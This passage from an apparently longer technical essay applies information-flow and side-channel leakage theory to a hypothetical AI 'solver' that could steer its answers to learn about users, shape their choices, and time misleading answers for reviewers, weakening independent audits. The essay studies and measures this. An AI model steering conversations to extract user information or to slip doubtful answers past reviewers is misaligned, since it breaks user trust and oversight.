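Iₐ(p) is the expected leakage from taking action a now. The sum is over the possible responses y, where pₐ(y) is the probability of y and pᵃʸ denotes the attacker's updated probabilities after seeing y. The attacker chooses the action that maximizes the immediate leakage plus the expected value of the remaining steps. The greedy attacker considers only Iₐ(p).

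For Köpf and Basin's four secrets, the middle cut gives 1 bit immediately and another at the next step, for a total of 2. A cut after the first secret gives about 0.81 bits immediately. A quarter of the time, this identifies the secret. Otherwise three secrets remain, and the best cut of those gives about 0.92 bits, so the two-step total is 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.92, or 1.5 bits.

An attacker can solve the equation by starting with the last step and working back to the first. The time this takes is proportional to:

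|X| × (|Y| × |A|)^(l + 1)

where |X|, |Y| and |A| are the numbers of secrets, responses and actions. The number of steps is now in an ordinary exponent, whereas in Köpf and Basin's exhaustive search it was in an exponent of an exponent. With 256 secrets, 256 actions, two responses and five steps, the calculation takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ basic operations. This is still a lot, but far fewer than a search through more than 10⁷⁴ strategies.

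If there are too many actions to list, even one step can be hard to plan. Boreale and Pampaloni describe a device with a one-bit secret whose actions are all the ways of assigning true or false to the variables in a logical formula. The device returns the secret if the assignment makes the formula true and returns 0 otherwise. The attacker learns nothing without finding an assignment that makes the formula true, which is NP-hard. Fixed and adaptive attackers face this difficulty equally.

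Boreale and Pampaloni use the backward calculation on a version of the hospital table in which the source adds −1, 0 or 1 to the age at random each time. The best adaptive strategy for two queries now starts with the age and gives about 2.40 bits, compared with 2.38 for the best fixed pair, ZIP code and age. The noise creates this small gap, which comes entirely from the case where the reported age is 68 and four patients are still possible. The discharge date is then the better second query because it splits them into two pairs, while the ZIP code splits them three to one. For every other reported age, the ZIP code is at least as useful as any other second query.

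The adaptive strategy uses three distinct questions and has two steps, so the theorem guarantees that a fixed plan can match it in six steps. Asking each question once, in three steps, is enough and gives about 2.56 bits.

### A limit that depends on what the attacker can react to

Another result limits how much adaptivity can help when both attackers take the same number of steps. Dupuis, Fehr and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Versus Non-Adaptive Strategies in the Quantum Setting with Applications*, start from a simple argument about an attacker who can use k bits of side information to choose their actions. An attacker without this information could guess it and then act as if the guess were right. The best guess is right with probability at least 1/2ᵏ, so:

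adaptive success probability ≤ 2ᵏ × fixed success probability

Dupuis and colleagues go on to prove a similar bound for quantum information, but the simple version is enough for side channels and conversations.

In an attack with n yes-or-no responses, the side information is the first n − 1 responses, because the last one arrives after the attacker has chosen every action. Adapting can therefore multiply the probability of a correct guess by at most 2ⁿ⁻¹. For three questions about eight numbers, the limit is 4 and the actual factor is 2. For 20 questions about a million numbers, the limit is about 524,000 and the actual factor is about 50,000.

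This bound holds even if the device remembers earlier steps, whereas Boreale and Pampaloni's theorem requires a stateless device. The attacker with a fixed plan commits to one branch of the adaptive strategy and takes its actions in the same order. If the device's responses match that branch, this attacker has had exactly the same interaction as the adaptive attacker, so the device's memory makes no difference.

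The bound applies to the probability of success, not to Shannon leakage. With 1,000 envelopes and a 1,000-bit message, the first opening can send the attacker to any of about 1,000 places, so k is about 10. The adaptive attacker always gets the message, while the attacker with a fixed plan gets it once in 500 attempts. That ratio of 500 is within the bound of 2¹⁰. The gap is about 9 bits in min-entropy leakage but 998 bits in Shannon leakage, because the fixed plan almost always fails completely. Anyone restricting what an attacker can react to should therefore check which kind of leakage the restriction limits.

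### Gains from adapting on a real chip

These examples have artificial sets of actions. In *Adaptive Chosen-Message Side-Channel Attacks*, Veyrat-Charvillon and Standaert attacked real hardware, a small commercial chip running the standard encryption method AES. They first measured the chip's behaviour to build a statistical model of it. During the attack, they used the model to choose each message to minimise the expected entropy of the key, one byte at a time. They compared this with sending random messages.

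| Attack on one byte of the key | Messages for over 20% success | Over 40% | Over 60% | Over 80% | Nearly 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random messages | 5 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 20 |
| Adaptive messages | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 16 |
| Adaptive, three measurement points | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Adapting saved between one and four messages, or roughly a fifth of the total. The last row shows a larger improvement, but those attacks also used three points from each measurement instead of one, so adapting accounts for only part of it.

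A modest gain for one byte can become a large one for the whole key. Veyrat-Charvillon and Standaert estimate the chance of recovering all 16 bytes of an AES-128 key by raising the chance for one byte to the power of 16, which assumes that all the bytes are equally difficult. After four messages, the chance for one byte is about 16% with random messages and 24% with adaptive ones. For the full key, the chances are about 2⁻⁴² and 2⁻³³, which differ by a factor of 2⁹, or roughly 500. Using three measurement points as well raises the factor to 2²⁶, or about 67 million. This could matter for a device that changes its key every four encryptions, although even the best of these attacks would succeed only about once in 65,000 attempts.

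In simulations, the gains were smaller when the attacker had no detailed model of the device and relied on a rule of thumb about how its power use depends on the data. This is probably because an attacker who can't predict the device's responses well can't choose messages as well.

The comparison with random messages only approximates the adaptivity gap. A carefully chosen fixed list might beat a random one, which would make the true gap smaller than these figures, but the adaptive attack was greedy, and a better one might have widened the gap. Random messages were already fairly effective against this chip, probably because AES scrambles its inputs so thoroughly that almost any message separates the possible keys to some extent. In that respect, this case is closer to the questions about binary digits than to the envelopes.

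## Answers as the attacker's moves: observing, influencing and adapting

In the attack on the AES chip, even the non-adaptive attacker sent messages. A question-answering AI can exert less influence than that, by giving answers that have little bearing on what the user asks next and reading whatever questions arrive. Any estimate of what a solver gains by steering needs a baseline like this, but it is surprisingly hard to say what a solver that isn't steering would do.

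### Watching, influencing and adapting

Most research on leakage has dealt with attackers who only watch. Boreale and Pampaloni call these attackers passive because they can eavesdrop on messages but can't interfere with how the messages are produced. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) describes the literature in the same way and gives CRIME, an attack on encrypted web traffic, as an example of a more active attack. The attacker adds text to a message that contains a secret cookie. The system compresses and encrypts the two together, and the attacker sees the length of the result. Compression shortens repetitions, so the result tends to be shorter if the added text matches part of the cookie. An attacker who adds nothing learns little more than the cookie's length. An attacker who tries a prepared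 list of guesses can learn which were right, and one who adapts can build on each partial match.

The leakage to the corresponding solvers can be written in the same notation as before. Let Y₁ … Yₙ be the queries that follow the solver's n answers. Then:

N(n) = I(X; Y₁ … Yₙ), if every answer is neutral

F(n) = the maximum of I(X; Y₁ … Yₙ) over all lists of n answers

A(n) = the maximum of I(X; Y₁ … Yₙ) over all strategies

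If the neutral answer is available, N(n) can't exceed F(n), because giving the neutral answer every time is one of the possible lists.

A real solver might learn much less than F(n) or A(n). *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) takes the same worst-case view of systems in which two parties supply inputs. It assumes that the parties choose inputs to maximise the flow of information, whereas some earlier models treated how the parties behave as a known part of the system.

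Taking the maximum matters because influence can also reduce leakage. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) discusses small programs in which an attacker can read a public variable p and change some untrusted variables, which start at zero. One program sets p to u × s, where s is secret and u is untrusted. A passive attacker always sees 0, while an active one can set u to 1 and read the secret. Another program sets p to u₁ if s is true and to 1 − u₂ if it is false. A passive attacker learns s, since p is 0 if s is true and 1 if it is false. An active attacker who sets u₁ to 1 and leaves u₂ at 0 sees 1 either way and learns nothing.

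Kanniwadi and Myers say that a program satisfies robust declassification if every active attacker is equivalent to some passive one. For a solver, this would mean that A(n) equals N(n), so the solver would gain nothing from influence or adaptivity. But the program with two untrusted variables satisfies robust declassification and still reveals its secret to any observer, so leakage can be very high even when the gain is zero.

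A solver can also control the next query completely and learn nothing from it. If a chatbot tells everyone to type "yes" to continue, and everyone does, their replies reveal nothing about them. *Performative Power* (2022) points out that a firm with enough influence over people can improve its predictions by steering them towards more predictable behaviour. Doing the same would hinder a solver that wanted to learn about its users, because it needs different people to respond differently. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) draws a related distinction for systems such as auctions, where secrets and outputs affect each other in turn. It counts only the flow from secrets to outputs as leakage, and treats the reverse flow as a feature of the system.

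### A user with two secret bits

The following model and its numbers are invented. A user asks a solver why their laptop is slow. The secret is two bits: b₁ is 1 if the laptop is for work and 0 if it is for home use, and b₂ is 1 if the user has backed up their files and 0 if not. The bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The opening question reveals nothing about either bit. After each answer, the user sends one of two follow-ups, labelled 0 and 1, responding to each answer as if it were the only one.

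The solver has four possible answers:

- The neutral answer gives general advice. The follow-up matches b₁ with probability 0.6.
- The coarse answer gives separate instructions for work and home laptops. The follow-up matches b₁ with probability 0.9.
- One fine answer explains how to protect files on a work laptop. If the user has a work laptop, the follow-up matches b₂ with probability 0.9. Otherwise it is random.
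- The other fine answer does the same for home laptops. Only home users' follow-ups depend on b₂, and work users' are random.

If a follow-up matches a uniformly random bit with probability p, it leaks 1 − h(p) bits, where h(p) is the Shannon entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

The leakage is about 0.029 bits for p = 0.6 and 0.531 bits for p = 0.9.

Suppose the solver gives the neutral answer twice. The two follow-ups agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The value they both indicate then has a probability of 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69, which leaves 0.890 bits of uncertainty about b₁. If they disagree, they cancel out and the solver is back at 1 bit. The leakage is therefore:

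N(2) = 1 − (0.52 × 0.890 + 0.48 × 1) ≈ 0.057 bits

For the other two solvers, the calculation depends on how much a fine answer reveals. Let q be the probability, given what the solver has seen, that the user belongs to the group the answer is meant for. If the solver knows nothing about b₂, the follow-up is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is 1 bit. Once the user's two bits are known, the entropy is h(0.9) if the user is in the intended group and 1 bit otherwise. On average, knowing both bits therefore lowers the entropy by q × (1 − h(0.9)), or 0.531q bits.

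The best fixed pair is the coarse answer and one of the fine ones. The coarse answer leaks 0.531 bits. The solver has to choose the fine answer in advance, so it suits the user only half the time:

F(2) = 0.531 + 0.5 × 0.531 ≈ 0.797 bits

Giving the coarse answer twice leaks 0.742 bits, giving both fine answers leaks 0.531, and giving the same fine answer twice leaks 0.456. Every pair that includes the neutral answer leaks less than 0.55 bits.

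An adaptive solver can use the follow-up to the coarse answer to choose between the fine ones. It picks correctly nine times in ten:

A(2) = 0.531 + 0.9 × 0.531 ≈ 1.009 bits

Working backwards with the Bellman equation confirms that no other two-step strategy leaks more.

Of the total increase of 0.952 bits over the neutral solver, 0.740 bits (78%) come from influence and the remaining 0.212 bits are the adaptivity gap. The solver's chance of guessing both bits correctly is 0.30 with neutral answers, 0.63 with the best fixed pair and 0.81 with the adaptive strategy, so influence accounts for about 65% of the increase by that measure.

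Those shares depend on the numbers in the model. A fixed fine answer does fairly well here because there are only two groups of users. If there were a thousand groups, each with its own fine answer, an answer chosen in advance would nearly always be wrong, and adaptivity would account for much more of the increase, as in the example with the envelopes. The contribution of influence also has to be measured before that of adaptivity, because a solver that can only give neutral answers has nothing to adapt.

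*Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* similarly splits the total advantage of a tester who must decide which of several hypotheses is true. One part comes from choosing when to stop collecting data, and the other from choosing what to measure next. In its worked example, with two hypotheses and two noisy measurements, choosing what to measure accounts for at most about 13% of the saving. Only this smaller part is relevant to a solver, which usually can't decide when a conversation ends. The paper also finds that, in long tests, a tester can get the benefit of adapting by adapting only coarsely. The tester begins with measurements that separate all the hypotheses, then switches to the ones best suited to the most likely hypothesis. The solver with two bits to find does much the same, making only one decision that depends on what the user has sent.

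### Influence can raise the ceiling

More turns change the comparison, because the neutral solver is working towards a lower limit than the others.

| Answers given | Bits, neutral | Bits, best fixed | Bits, best adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.057 | 0.797 | 1.009 |
| 3 | 0.084 | 1.062 | 1.268 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The follow-up to a neutral answer doesn't depend on b₂. A neutral solver would learn nothing about the user's backups however long they talked, so its leakage ceiling is 1 bit. The adaptive solver exceeds that ceiling after two answers. With the fine answers, both bits affect what the user sends, so the ceiling rises to 2 bits.

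Adaptivity has no such effect on a user who responds to each answer independently of earlier turns, because a fixed plan then has the same upper limit as an adaptive strategy. In this model, the fixed solver never learns much less than the adaptive one. By giving the coarse answer and both fine ones, it learns more in three turns than the adaptive solver does in two. The adaptive solver's best three-turn strategy is to give the coarse answer twice, then the matching fine answer if the follow-ups agree or the coarse answer again if they disagree.

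Influence doesn't always raise the ceiling. If the solver had only the neutral and coarse answers, it could still learn nothing about b₂. The coarse answer would only help it learn b₁ much faster, since it would take at least 19 neutral answers to leak as much as one coarse answer. If the solver had only the coarse answer and the fine answer for work laptops, the ceiling would be 1.5 bits, because it could never tell home users with backups from those without.

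Two solvers might leak similar amounts in a short conversation, even though one would eventually learn whether the user has backups and the other never could.

### Comparing a solver with an honest one

The definitions are too broad if they count every dependence on the user's queries as adapting, because every competent chatbot would then be an adaptive attacker. A helpful answer has to depend on the query: someone who asks how long a dental practice has to report an attack wants an answer to that question. A solver with a fixed list of answers would be useless after the first turn.

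In the model, an honest solver might begin with the coarse answer, which covers both kinds of laptop, because it doesn't know which kind the user has. If the follow-up appears to be about a work laptop, the solver then explains how to protect files on one. This is the same as the best adaptive strategy. The solver learns 1.009 bits even though it has no interest in the user, and a comparison with neutral answers would count 0.952 of those bits as influence and adaptivity.

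It therefore makes more sense to compare a solver with an honest answerer, which answers each query as it would if information about the user were worth nothing to it. If H(n) is the leakage to this honest answerer, a solver could gain at most A(n) − H(n) by steering. This difference depends heavily on what the honest answerer would say. Suppose it starts with the neutral answer and then gives the fine answer that the follow-up points to. The leakage to it is then 0.029 + 0.6 × 0.531, or about 0.348 bits.

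| Baseline | Bits leaked to the baseline | Extra bits for the best adaptive solver |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral answer twice | 0.057 | 0.952 |
| Honest: neutral, then the fine answer on the user's topic | 0.348 | 0.661 |
| Best fixed pair | 0.797 | 0.212 |
| Honest: coarse, then the fine answer on the user's topic | 1.009 | 0 |

Cryptographers use a similar baseline in multiparty computation, where several parties calculate something together without revealing their inputs. *SoK* (2025) explains that a semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to infer what it can from the messages it sees, while a malicious party may deviate in any way. An honest answerer resembles the semi-honest party because it may infer everything it can from the user's queries, but it doesn't choose its answers to learn more.

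The auction example in Kanniwadi and Myers shows why a baseline shouldn't remove too much. Alice and Bob submit sealed bids, and a badly designed system lets Bob set his bid to Alice's plus one without seeing hers. To identify the flaw, Kanniwadi and Myers compare Bob with a version of him who can still bid but can't make his bid depend on information he isn't allowed to read. If the baseline Bob couldn't bid at all, there would be no auction to compare. Similarly, a baseline solver whose answers ignored users' questions would remove too much, because users couldn't have a conversation with it.

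Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, reached a similar conclusion about programs designed to release some secret information. Their basic requirement is that an attacker should not be able to affect what the program releases or whether it releases it. They found this too restrictive for many systems that are secure enough in practice, and defined a weaker property that allows untrusted data to have a limited effect on what is released.

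Research on prediction has the same problem with baselines. *Performative Prediction* (2023) considers models whose predictions change the behaviour they predict. It splits a new model's error into the error on data produced under some reference model and the change in error that results when the new model alters the data. It calls reducing the first "learning" and reducing the second "steering". The choice of reference model changes the size of each part but not the total.

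In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed comparing users' preferences under a recommender with how those preferences would drift if it picked items at random, as an approximation to having no recommender. Comparing them with the users' initial preferences would flag every ordinary change of taste as a possible problem. For a solver, random answers would be a poor baseline, because people would ask about the nonsense they had just received.

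The main weakness of the honest baseline is that a question can have many honest answers. The two honest answerers in the table differ by 0.661 bits, and a solver could choose the coarse opening to learn more about its users, then defend it as more thorough. The baseline therefore has to come from a rule that ignores what the follow-ups reveal. One could, for example, collect answers from several experts who never see the users' replies and calculate a range for H(n). Reporting H(n) itself would also be sensible, because a solver that gains nothing by steering may still learn a lot.

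### Staying on topic

Requiring a solver to stay on topic leaves it fewer answers to choose from, which can make adaptivity more valuable. Suppose that, without that restriction, the solver could also ask everybody directly whether they have backups, and that the follow-up would match b₂ with probability 0.9. It could then give the coarse answer and ask the direct question, learning 1.062 bits with a fixed plan. No answer in the model leaks more than 0.531 bits, so an adaptive solver couldn't do better.

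But the user asked about a slow laptop, so a question about backups may seem out of place. If the solver doesn't ask it, it has to raise backups through advice that interests only some users, and it helps to know which ones.

A stricter rule might allow a fine answer only if the user's last follow-up pointed to that kind of laptop. The adaptive solver loses nothing, because it was going to follow that rule anyway. The fixed solver can no longer plan to use either fine answer, since each would be off topic for some possible follow-ups. Its best plan is to give the coarse answer twice.

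| Answers allowed | Bits, best fixed | Bits, best adaptive | Adaptivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four and the direct question | 1.062 | 1.062 | 0 |
| All four | 0.797 | 1.009 | 0.212 |
| All four, but fine answers only on the user's topic | 0.742 | 1.009 | 0.267 |
| Neutral and coarse only | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0 |

From the first row to the third, the adaptive solver loses only 0.053 bits, while the fixed solver loses 0.320. The adaptivity gap grows mainly because the fixed solver gets worse, so a larger gap doesn't mean that the user has lost more privacy.

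If the rule excludes the fine answers altogether, the gap disappears. The solver could then imitate the follow-up to a neutral answer by adding noise to the follow-up to a coarse one, and *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* finds no benefit from adapting under that condition. A(n) would also equal H(n) if each query had only one acceptable answer, because the solver would have no choice to make. Few real questions have only one acceptable answer, though. Even when the facts are settled, a solver can usually choose which example to give, which exception to mention and what to put last, and any of these could affect what the user asks next.

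## People who follow suggestions, remember and change

After a chatbot explains ransomware to someone who has never heard of it, that person's next message may well contain the word. A system that judges expertise from vocabulary could then overestimate theirs, when they only copied the word from the answer. People pick up words from what they read, remember earlier messages, lose patience and change their minds. A chip under a timing attack does none of these things, and some of the results in the earlier sections depend on people not doing them either.

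### Queries that repeat the solver's suggestion

Suppose a solver ends its answer by mentioning either backups or passwords, chosen by a fair coin toss. There are two equally common types of user, and every user then asks about one of the two topics.

If everybody asks about the topic that the solver mentioned, the answer and the query always match, so they share 1 bit of mutual information. But the query gives the solver no information about the user, because both types of user behave the same way and the solver could have predicted the query in advance.

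Now suppose that one type of user follows the suggestion and the other type always asks about the topic that wasn't suggested. Someone who reads only the queries or only the answers learns nothing about a user's type, because both types ask about backups half the time and a coin toss picks each suggestion. But anyone who reads both can check whether the topics match and so learn the type, which is 1 bit of information.

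Measuring how strongly queries depend on answers therefore gives 1 bit when the solver learns nothing and 0 bits when it learns everything. Measuring what the queries reveal by themselves gives 0 bits in both cases.

Cryptographers use the same trick to protect secrets. *Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of the "dining cryptographers" protocol in which someone with a secret bit tosses a coin and announces whether the two match. The announcement reveals the secret to anyone who can see the coin and nothing to anyone else. A solver's suggestion plays the role of the coin, and the solver always knows what it suggested. An auditor who has only a log of the users' messages doesn't, and could conclude that the solver had learned nothing.

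Most users would probably be less consistent. Suppose one type follows the suggestion 90% of the time and the other 60%. The topic of the query is still equally likely to be backups or passwords, so its entropy is 1 bit. If S is the suggestion and Y is the query, that bit splits into three parts:

H(Y) = I(S;Y) + I(X;Y|S) + H(Y|X,S)

The first part repeats the suggestion, the second reveals something about the user and the third is chance.

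| Users | Bits that repeat the suggestion | Bits about the user | Bits of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the suggestion | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One type follows it, the other does the opposite | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One type follows it 90% of the time, the other 60% | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.72 |

In the last row, the suggestion affects the query twice as much as the user's type does. An experiment finding that a chatbot's suggestions strongly affect what people ask next would not, by itself, show that the chatbot learns much about them.

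### Adding up the leakage turn by turn

The formulas for N(n), F(n) and A(n) count only what the queries reveal. That is enough if the solver chooses its answers by a deterministic rule, because anyone who knows the rule can work out each answer from the queries before it. If the solver chooses its answers partly at random, the formulas must also include the answers. Boreale and Pampaloni show how to do this by treating each action as part of the observation that follows it.

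They also argue that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly. Randomness helps against an opponent who might anticipate the next move, and a device isn't such an opponent. In the example with two types, a solver that always mentions backups learns as much as one that tosses a coin. Randomness might help if the user suspected steering and started to answer strategically.

With the answers included, the leakage has a simple form. Write Sₜ for the solver's answer at turn t, Yₜ for the query that follows it, and "past" for everything in the conversation before Sₜ. The expression I(X;Y|Z) means the average drop in uncertainty about X that Y brings to someone who already knows Z. The chain rule, a basic identity in information theory, gives one term for each answer and one for each query:

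leakage = I(X; opening query) + Σ [ I(X; Sₜ | past) + I(X; Yₜ | past, Sₜ) ]

The solver chooses Sₜ on the basis of the past and perhaps a coin toss. The coin has nothing to do with the user, so Sₜ adds no information about X for someone who already knows the past. The first term in the brackets is zero, which leaves:

leakage = I(X; opening query) + Σ I(X; Yₜ | past, Sₜ)

The leakage at each turn is therefore how much the new query reveals to someone who has read the whole conversation so far, including the latest answer. If everyone follows the suggestion, this reader could have predicted the query, so the leakage is 0. If one type does the opposite, the leakage is 1 bit. For the best adaptive strategy in the laptop example, the two terms are 0.531 and 0.478 bits, which add up to the 1.009 bits calculated earlier.

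The derivation assumes that the solver knows nothing about the user beyond the conversation. An assistant with notes on earlier sessions might choose an answer because of something in those notes, and the answer could then reveal it to anyone reading along, though the assistant already knew it. One can deal with this by counting the notes as part of the past.

### When an answer changes the person

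So far, the secret has stayed the same while the solver learned about it. This is reasonable for some facts, such as where someone worked last year, but answers can change what people know, want or own.

Suppose someone without backups asks which of two programs to use. The solver has no reason to prefer either, so it recommends one by coin toss. Eight people in ten install the recommended program, and the rest install the other. Each person's next question is about a setting in the program they installed, which reveals their choice.

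At the start, the solver has 1 bit of uncertainty about which program the person will install. After making its recommendation, it can already guess correctly with probability 0.8, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The person's next query removes the rest. Of the 1 bit the solver gains in total, 0.72 bits come from what the person wrote and 0.28 bits come from the solver's own influence.

Directed information is a measure that separates these amounts. Massey introduced it in 1990 and credited the idea to Marko. In *The Capacity of Channels with Feedback*, Tatikonda and Mitter generalise it and use it to find how fast a sender can transmit messages when the sender can see what has already arrived. Such a sender's later signals depend on what the receiver got earlier, and mutual information includes that dependence even though the sender didn't transmit it. Tatikonda and Mitter quote Massey's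 remark that "statistical dependence, unlike causality, has no inherent directivity".

To apply this to a conversation, write Xₜ for the facts about the person at turn t, and Oₜ for the query at that turn together with the solver's answer. Then over n turns:

mutual information = Σ I(X₁ … Xₙ; Oₜ | O₁ … Oₜ₋₁)

directed information = Σ I(X₁ … Xₜ; Oₜ | O₁ … Oₜ₋₁)

The two sums differ only in where the list of X's stops. Mutual information relates each turn to the person's whole future as well as their past, while directed information stops at the present. The difference between them is the flow in the opposite direction, from the conversation to the person:

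Σ I(Xₜ; O₁ … Oₜ₋₁ | X₁ … Xₜ₋₁)

In the example, 0.72 bits flow from the person to the solver and 0.28 bits flow back.

Alvim, Andrés and Palamidessi count only the flow from secrets to observations as leakage, and Alvim explains why in *Formal approaches to information hiding*. The usual models treat the attacker's knowledge of the secrets' probabilities as prior knowledge rather than leakage. How people react to a system's outputs is likewise a fact about the people, not the system. An attacker who knows how they react has more prior knowledge, but the system hasn't leaked anything.

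In one of Alvim's examples, a system outputs coin tosses that don't depend on any secret. Each new secret is a copy of the last output. From the second step on, the secrets and outputs share information, even though the system leaks nothing.

Another example shows that the ordinary table of probabilities stops working as a description of the system because it also depends on how users behave. A website offers a cheap or an expensive product with equal probability, and then either a rich or a poor buyer takes it. The offer is public and the buyer's identity is secret. If poor buyers take two-thirds of the cheap offers and one-third of the expensive ones, then the probability that the offer was cheap, given that the buyer was poor, is 2/3. If they instead take only one-sixth of the expensive offers, that probability rises to 4/5, although the website behaves exactly as before.

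If the facts about the person don't change during the conversation, the solver's answers have no effect on them, so directed information equals mutual information and the leakage formulas in the earlier sections need no correction. The choice between the two measures matters only for facts that the solver's answers can change.

The argument is less convincing for those facts when applied to a solver. Boreale and Pampaloni doubt that the attacker in this model can influence the next observation, and Mardziel and colleagues say the model covers only passive attackers. It seems fair to treat people's reactions as outside knowledge if the attacker only watches them. But a solver writes the answers that people react to, and might choose them for the reactions they produce.

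A solver that influences a person's choices can predict them without having discovered anything about the person. Suppose it always recommends the same backup program and everyone installs it. The directed information is zero, and so is the mutual information, because once everyone has the same program, a query has no uncertainty to remove. Without the recommendation, the solver would have had an even chance of guessing which program a given person used, but now it is always right.

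This could matter for Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits. If a solver's answers have taught a chemist to look for certain signs of a good polymer, the solver can predict what the chemist will approve almost as well as if it had learned the chemist's own standards. The audit is then less independent, even though the chemist revealed nothing. So for facts that answers can change, it makes sense to report both the directed information and how much better the solver can predict the person than it could have if an honest answerer had answered the same questions.

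### People who remember and leave

The turn-by-turn formula works for people who remember earlier answers, because each term depends on the whole conversation. But the theorem that a long enough fixed plan can match any adaptive strategy does not apply to them.

For a stateless device, the probability of a series of responses, given the secret x, is a product:

P(y₁, y₂, … | x) = p(y₁ | x, s₁) × p(y₂ | x, s₂) × …

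Because each factor depends on only one action, Boreale and Pampaloni can reorder the responses to the long fixed plan and drop the unused ones, whose probabilities sum to 1.

This step fails for a person. The second factor becomes p(y₂ | x, s₁, y₁, s₂), and later factors depend on everything before them, so reordering or adding answers changes the factors.

As a result, a fixed plan may never catch up. In the laptop example without noise, the coarse answer reveals whether the laptop is for work or home, and the fine answer for the right kind of laptop reveals whether the user has backups. Suppose a user who gets the fine answer for the wrong kind decides the chatbot hasn't understood the problem and leaves.

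An adaptive solver gives the coarse answer, then the right fine answer, and learns both bits in two turns. A fixed plan has to give one of the fine answers first. Half the users leave at that point, so the solver never learns whether they have backups and gets only 1.5 bits, however long the plan is. If those users had stayed and replied at random, the plan could have given the other fine answer next and reached 2 bits in three turns, as the theorem guarantees.

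With 1,000 kinds of problem instead of two, a solver with a fixed plan would learn about backups from only one user in a thousand, while an adaptive solver would learn about them from every user. The two solvers therefore no longer have the same upper limit on leakage, but Dupuis and colleagues' limit on how much adapting can raise the chance of a correct guess still holds.

Memory can also make repetition useless. In the original, noisy version of the laptop example, giving the coarse answer twice raises the leakage from 0.531 to 0.742 bits, because the second follow-up provides an independent check on the first. But someone who remembers their first follow-up may repeat it, and then the leakage stays at 0.531 bits however many times the solver gives the coarse answer.

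But people, unlike devices, often correct misunderstandings. *Formal approaches to information hiding* describes a channel that loses one bit in five. If the sender can see which bits were lost, they can resend them. Similarly, a user who gets advice about the wrong kind of laptop might reply, "No, this is my work computer."

If users always corrected that mistake, the strategy of giving the coarse answer and then the fine answer that the follow-up points to would leak about 1.48 bits instead of 1.01, because whether the user made a correction would identify the kind of laptop for certain. In trying to be understood, the user reveals information that the solver would otherwise have to draw out.

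Planning ahead is harder when people remember earlier turns. Tatikonda and Mitter's channels allow each output to depend on all the earlier inputs and outputs, so they can describe such a person, but the solver needs many more probabilities. With four possible answers and two possible follow-ups, a stateless user of a given type needs a table with four rows. For a user who remembers everything, the table for the fifth turn has 4⁵ × 2⁴, or 16,384, rows. No solver could fill in that table from one person's conversations, although it might estimate many entries from conversations with other people.

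Boreale and Pampaloni's suggestion that testers can often use only fixed strategies is therefore risky for chatbots. A tester who sends real people through a fixed script may learn little because the script annoys them, whereas an assistant that responds to their questions could hold their attention for much longer.

### Secrets that change by themselves

People's circumstances also change for reasons unrelated to the solver, such as finishing a project, moving house or having a bad week. Mardziel and colleagues model this by letting the secret take a new value at each step, according to a rule that can depend on everything that has happened so far. As before, the attacker takes an action and sees an observation. At some point the attacker stops observing and acts on what they have learned, and a "gain function" scores the result.

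The model therefore separates learning from acting, unlike the earlier models. A solver, for example, might act by presenting a doubtful answer in the way a particular reviewer is most likely to accept.

It also requires specifying what the attacker wants to know, which could be the current secret, the secret at some earlier time, the whole history, or the rule by which the secret changes. For example, a chemist's current project, last year's project and way of choosing projects are different secrets, and a solver could know one without knowing the others.

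Most of the experiments again involve a drug dealer's stash in one of eight places, but the dealer now moves it to a new random place every four steps. The police watch one place at a time, in a fixed order, and learn only whether the stash is there. If the police have to raid on a date set in advance, moving the stash protects the dealer. Three stakeouts after a move, their chance of success is 1/2, but it falls back to 1/8 just after the next move.

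#### Waiting for the right moment

The police do much better if they can choose when to raid. Suppose they must act by step 5, the stash moves at step 4, and three stakeouts have found nothing. They could raid one of the five remaining places now, with a 1/5 chance of success. Or they could let the stash move, which makes everything they have learned worthless, and watch one place afterwards. They find the stash there with probability 1/8. Otherwise they choose one of the other seven places:

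1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × 1/7 = 1/4

Waiting is better, even though they throw away three observations to get one.

If the police have no deadline and lose nothing by waiting, they can wait until they see the stash. With three stakeouts between moves, they have a 3/8 chance of finding it in each round, and a chance of over 90% of finding it within five rounds. Mardziel and colleagues prove that an attacker who can choose when to act is never worse off with more time, provided that the value of success doesn't depend on the deadline.

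In a conversation, the changing secret might be whether a user is tired, in a hurry or struggling with the subject. A solver may be unlikely to know this at any particular moment, but over a month of conversations, one message could easily make it obvious. If the solver can choose when to give a misleading answer, the user's risk depends far more on that one message than on how much the solver knows on an average day. A solver that answers a single question and then forgets everything can't wait for such a message.

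#### When observing has a cost

In another experiment, each stakeout lowers the police's payoff by c, a successful raid adds 1, and a raid on the wrong place subtracts 1. The police can also choose not to watch or not to raid. Mardziel and colleagues find that the expected gain cannot exceed 1 − 7c, so watching is no longer worthwhile when c reaches 1/7, or about 0.143.

The number 7 comes from the average number of stakeouts per success. In one round of up to three, the police find the stash at the first, second or third stakeout with probability 1/8 each, and otherwise they have used all three. The average is therefore:

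(1 + 2 + 3)/8 + 3 × 5/8 = 21/8 stakeouts

Each round succeeds with probability 3/8, and 21/8 divided by 3/8 is 7.

For a solver, the penalty for steering might be that an answer chosen for what the follow-up will reveal is slightly less helpful, so the user rates it lower or leaves. The 1/7 threshold applies only to this example, but a high enough penalty could make steering pointless in general.

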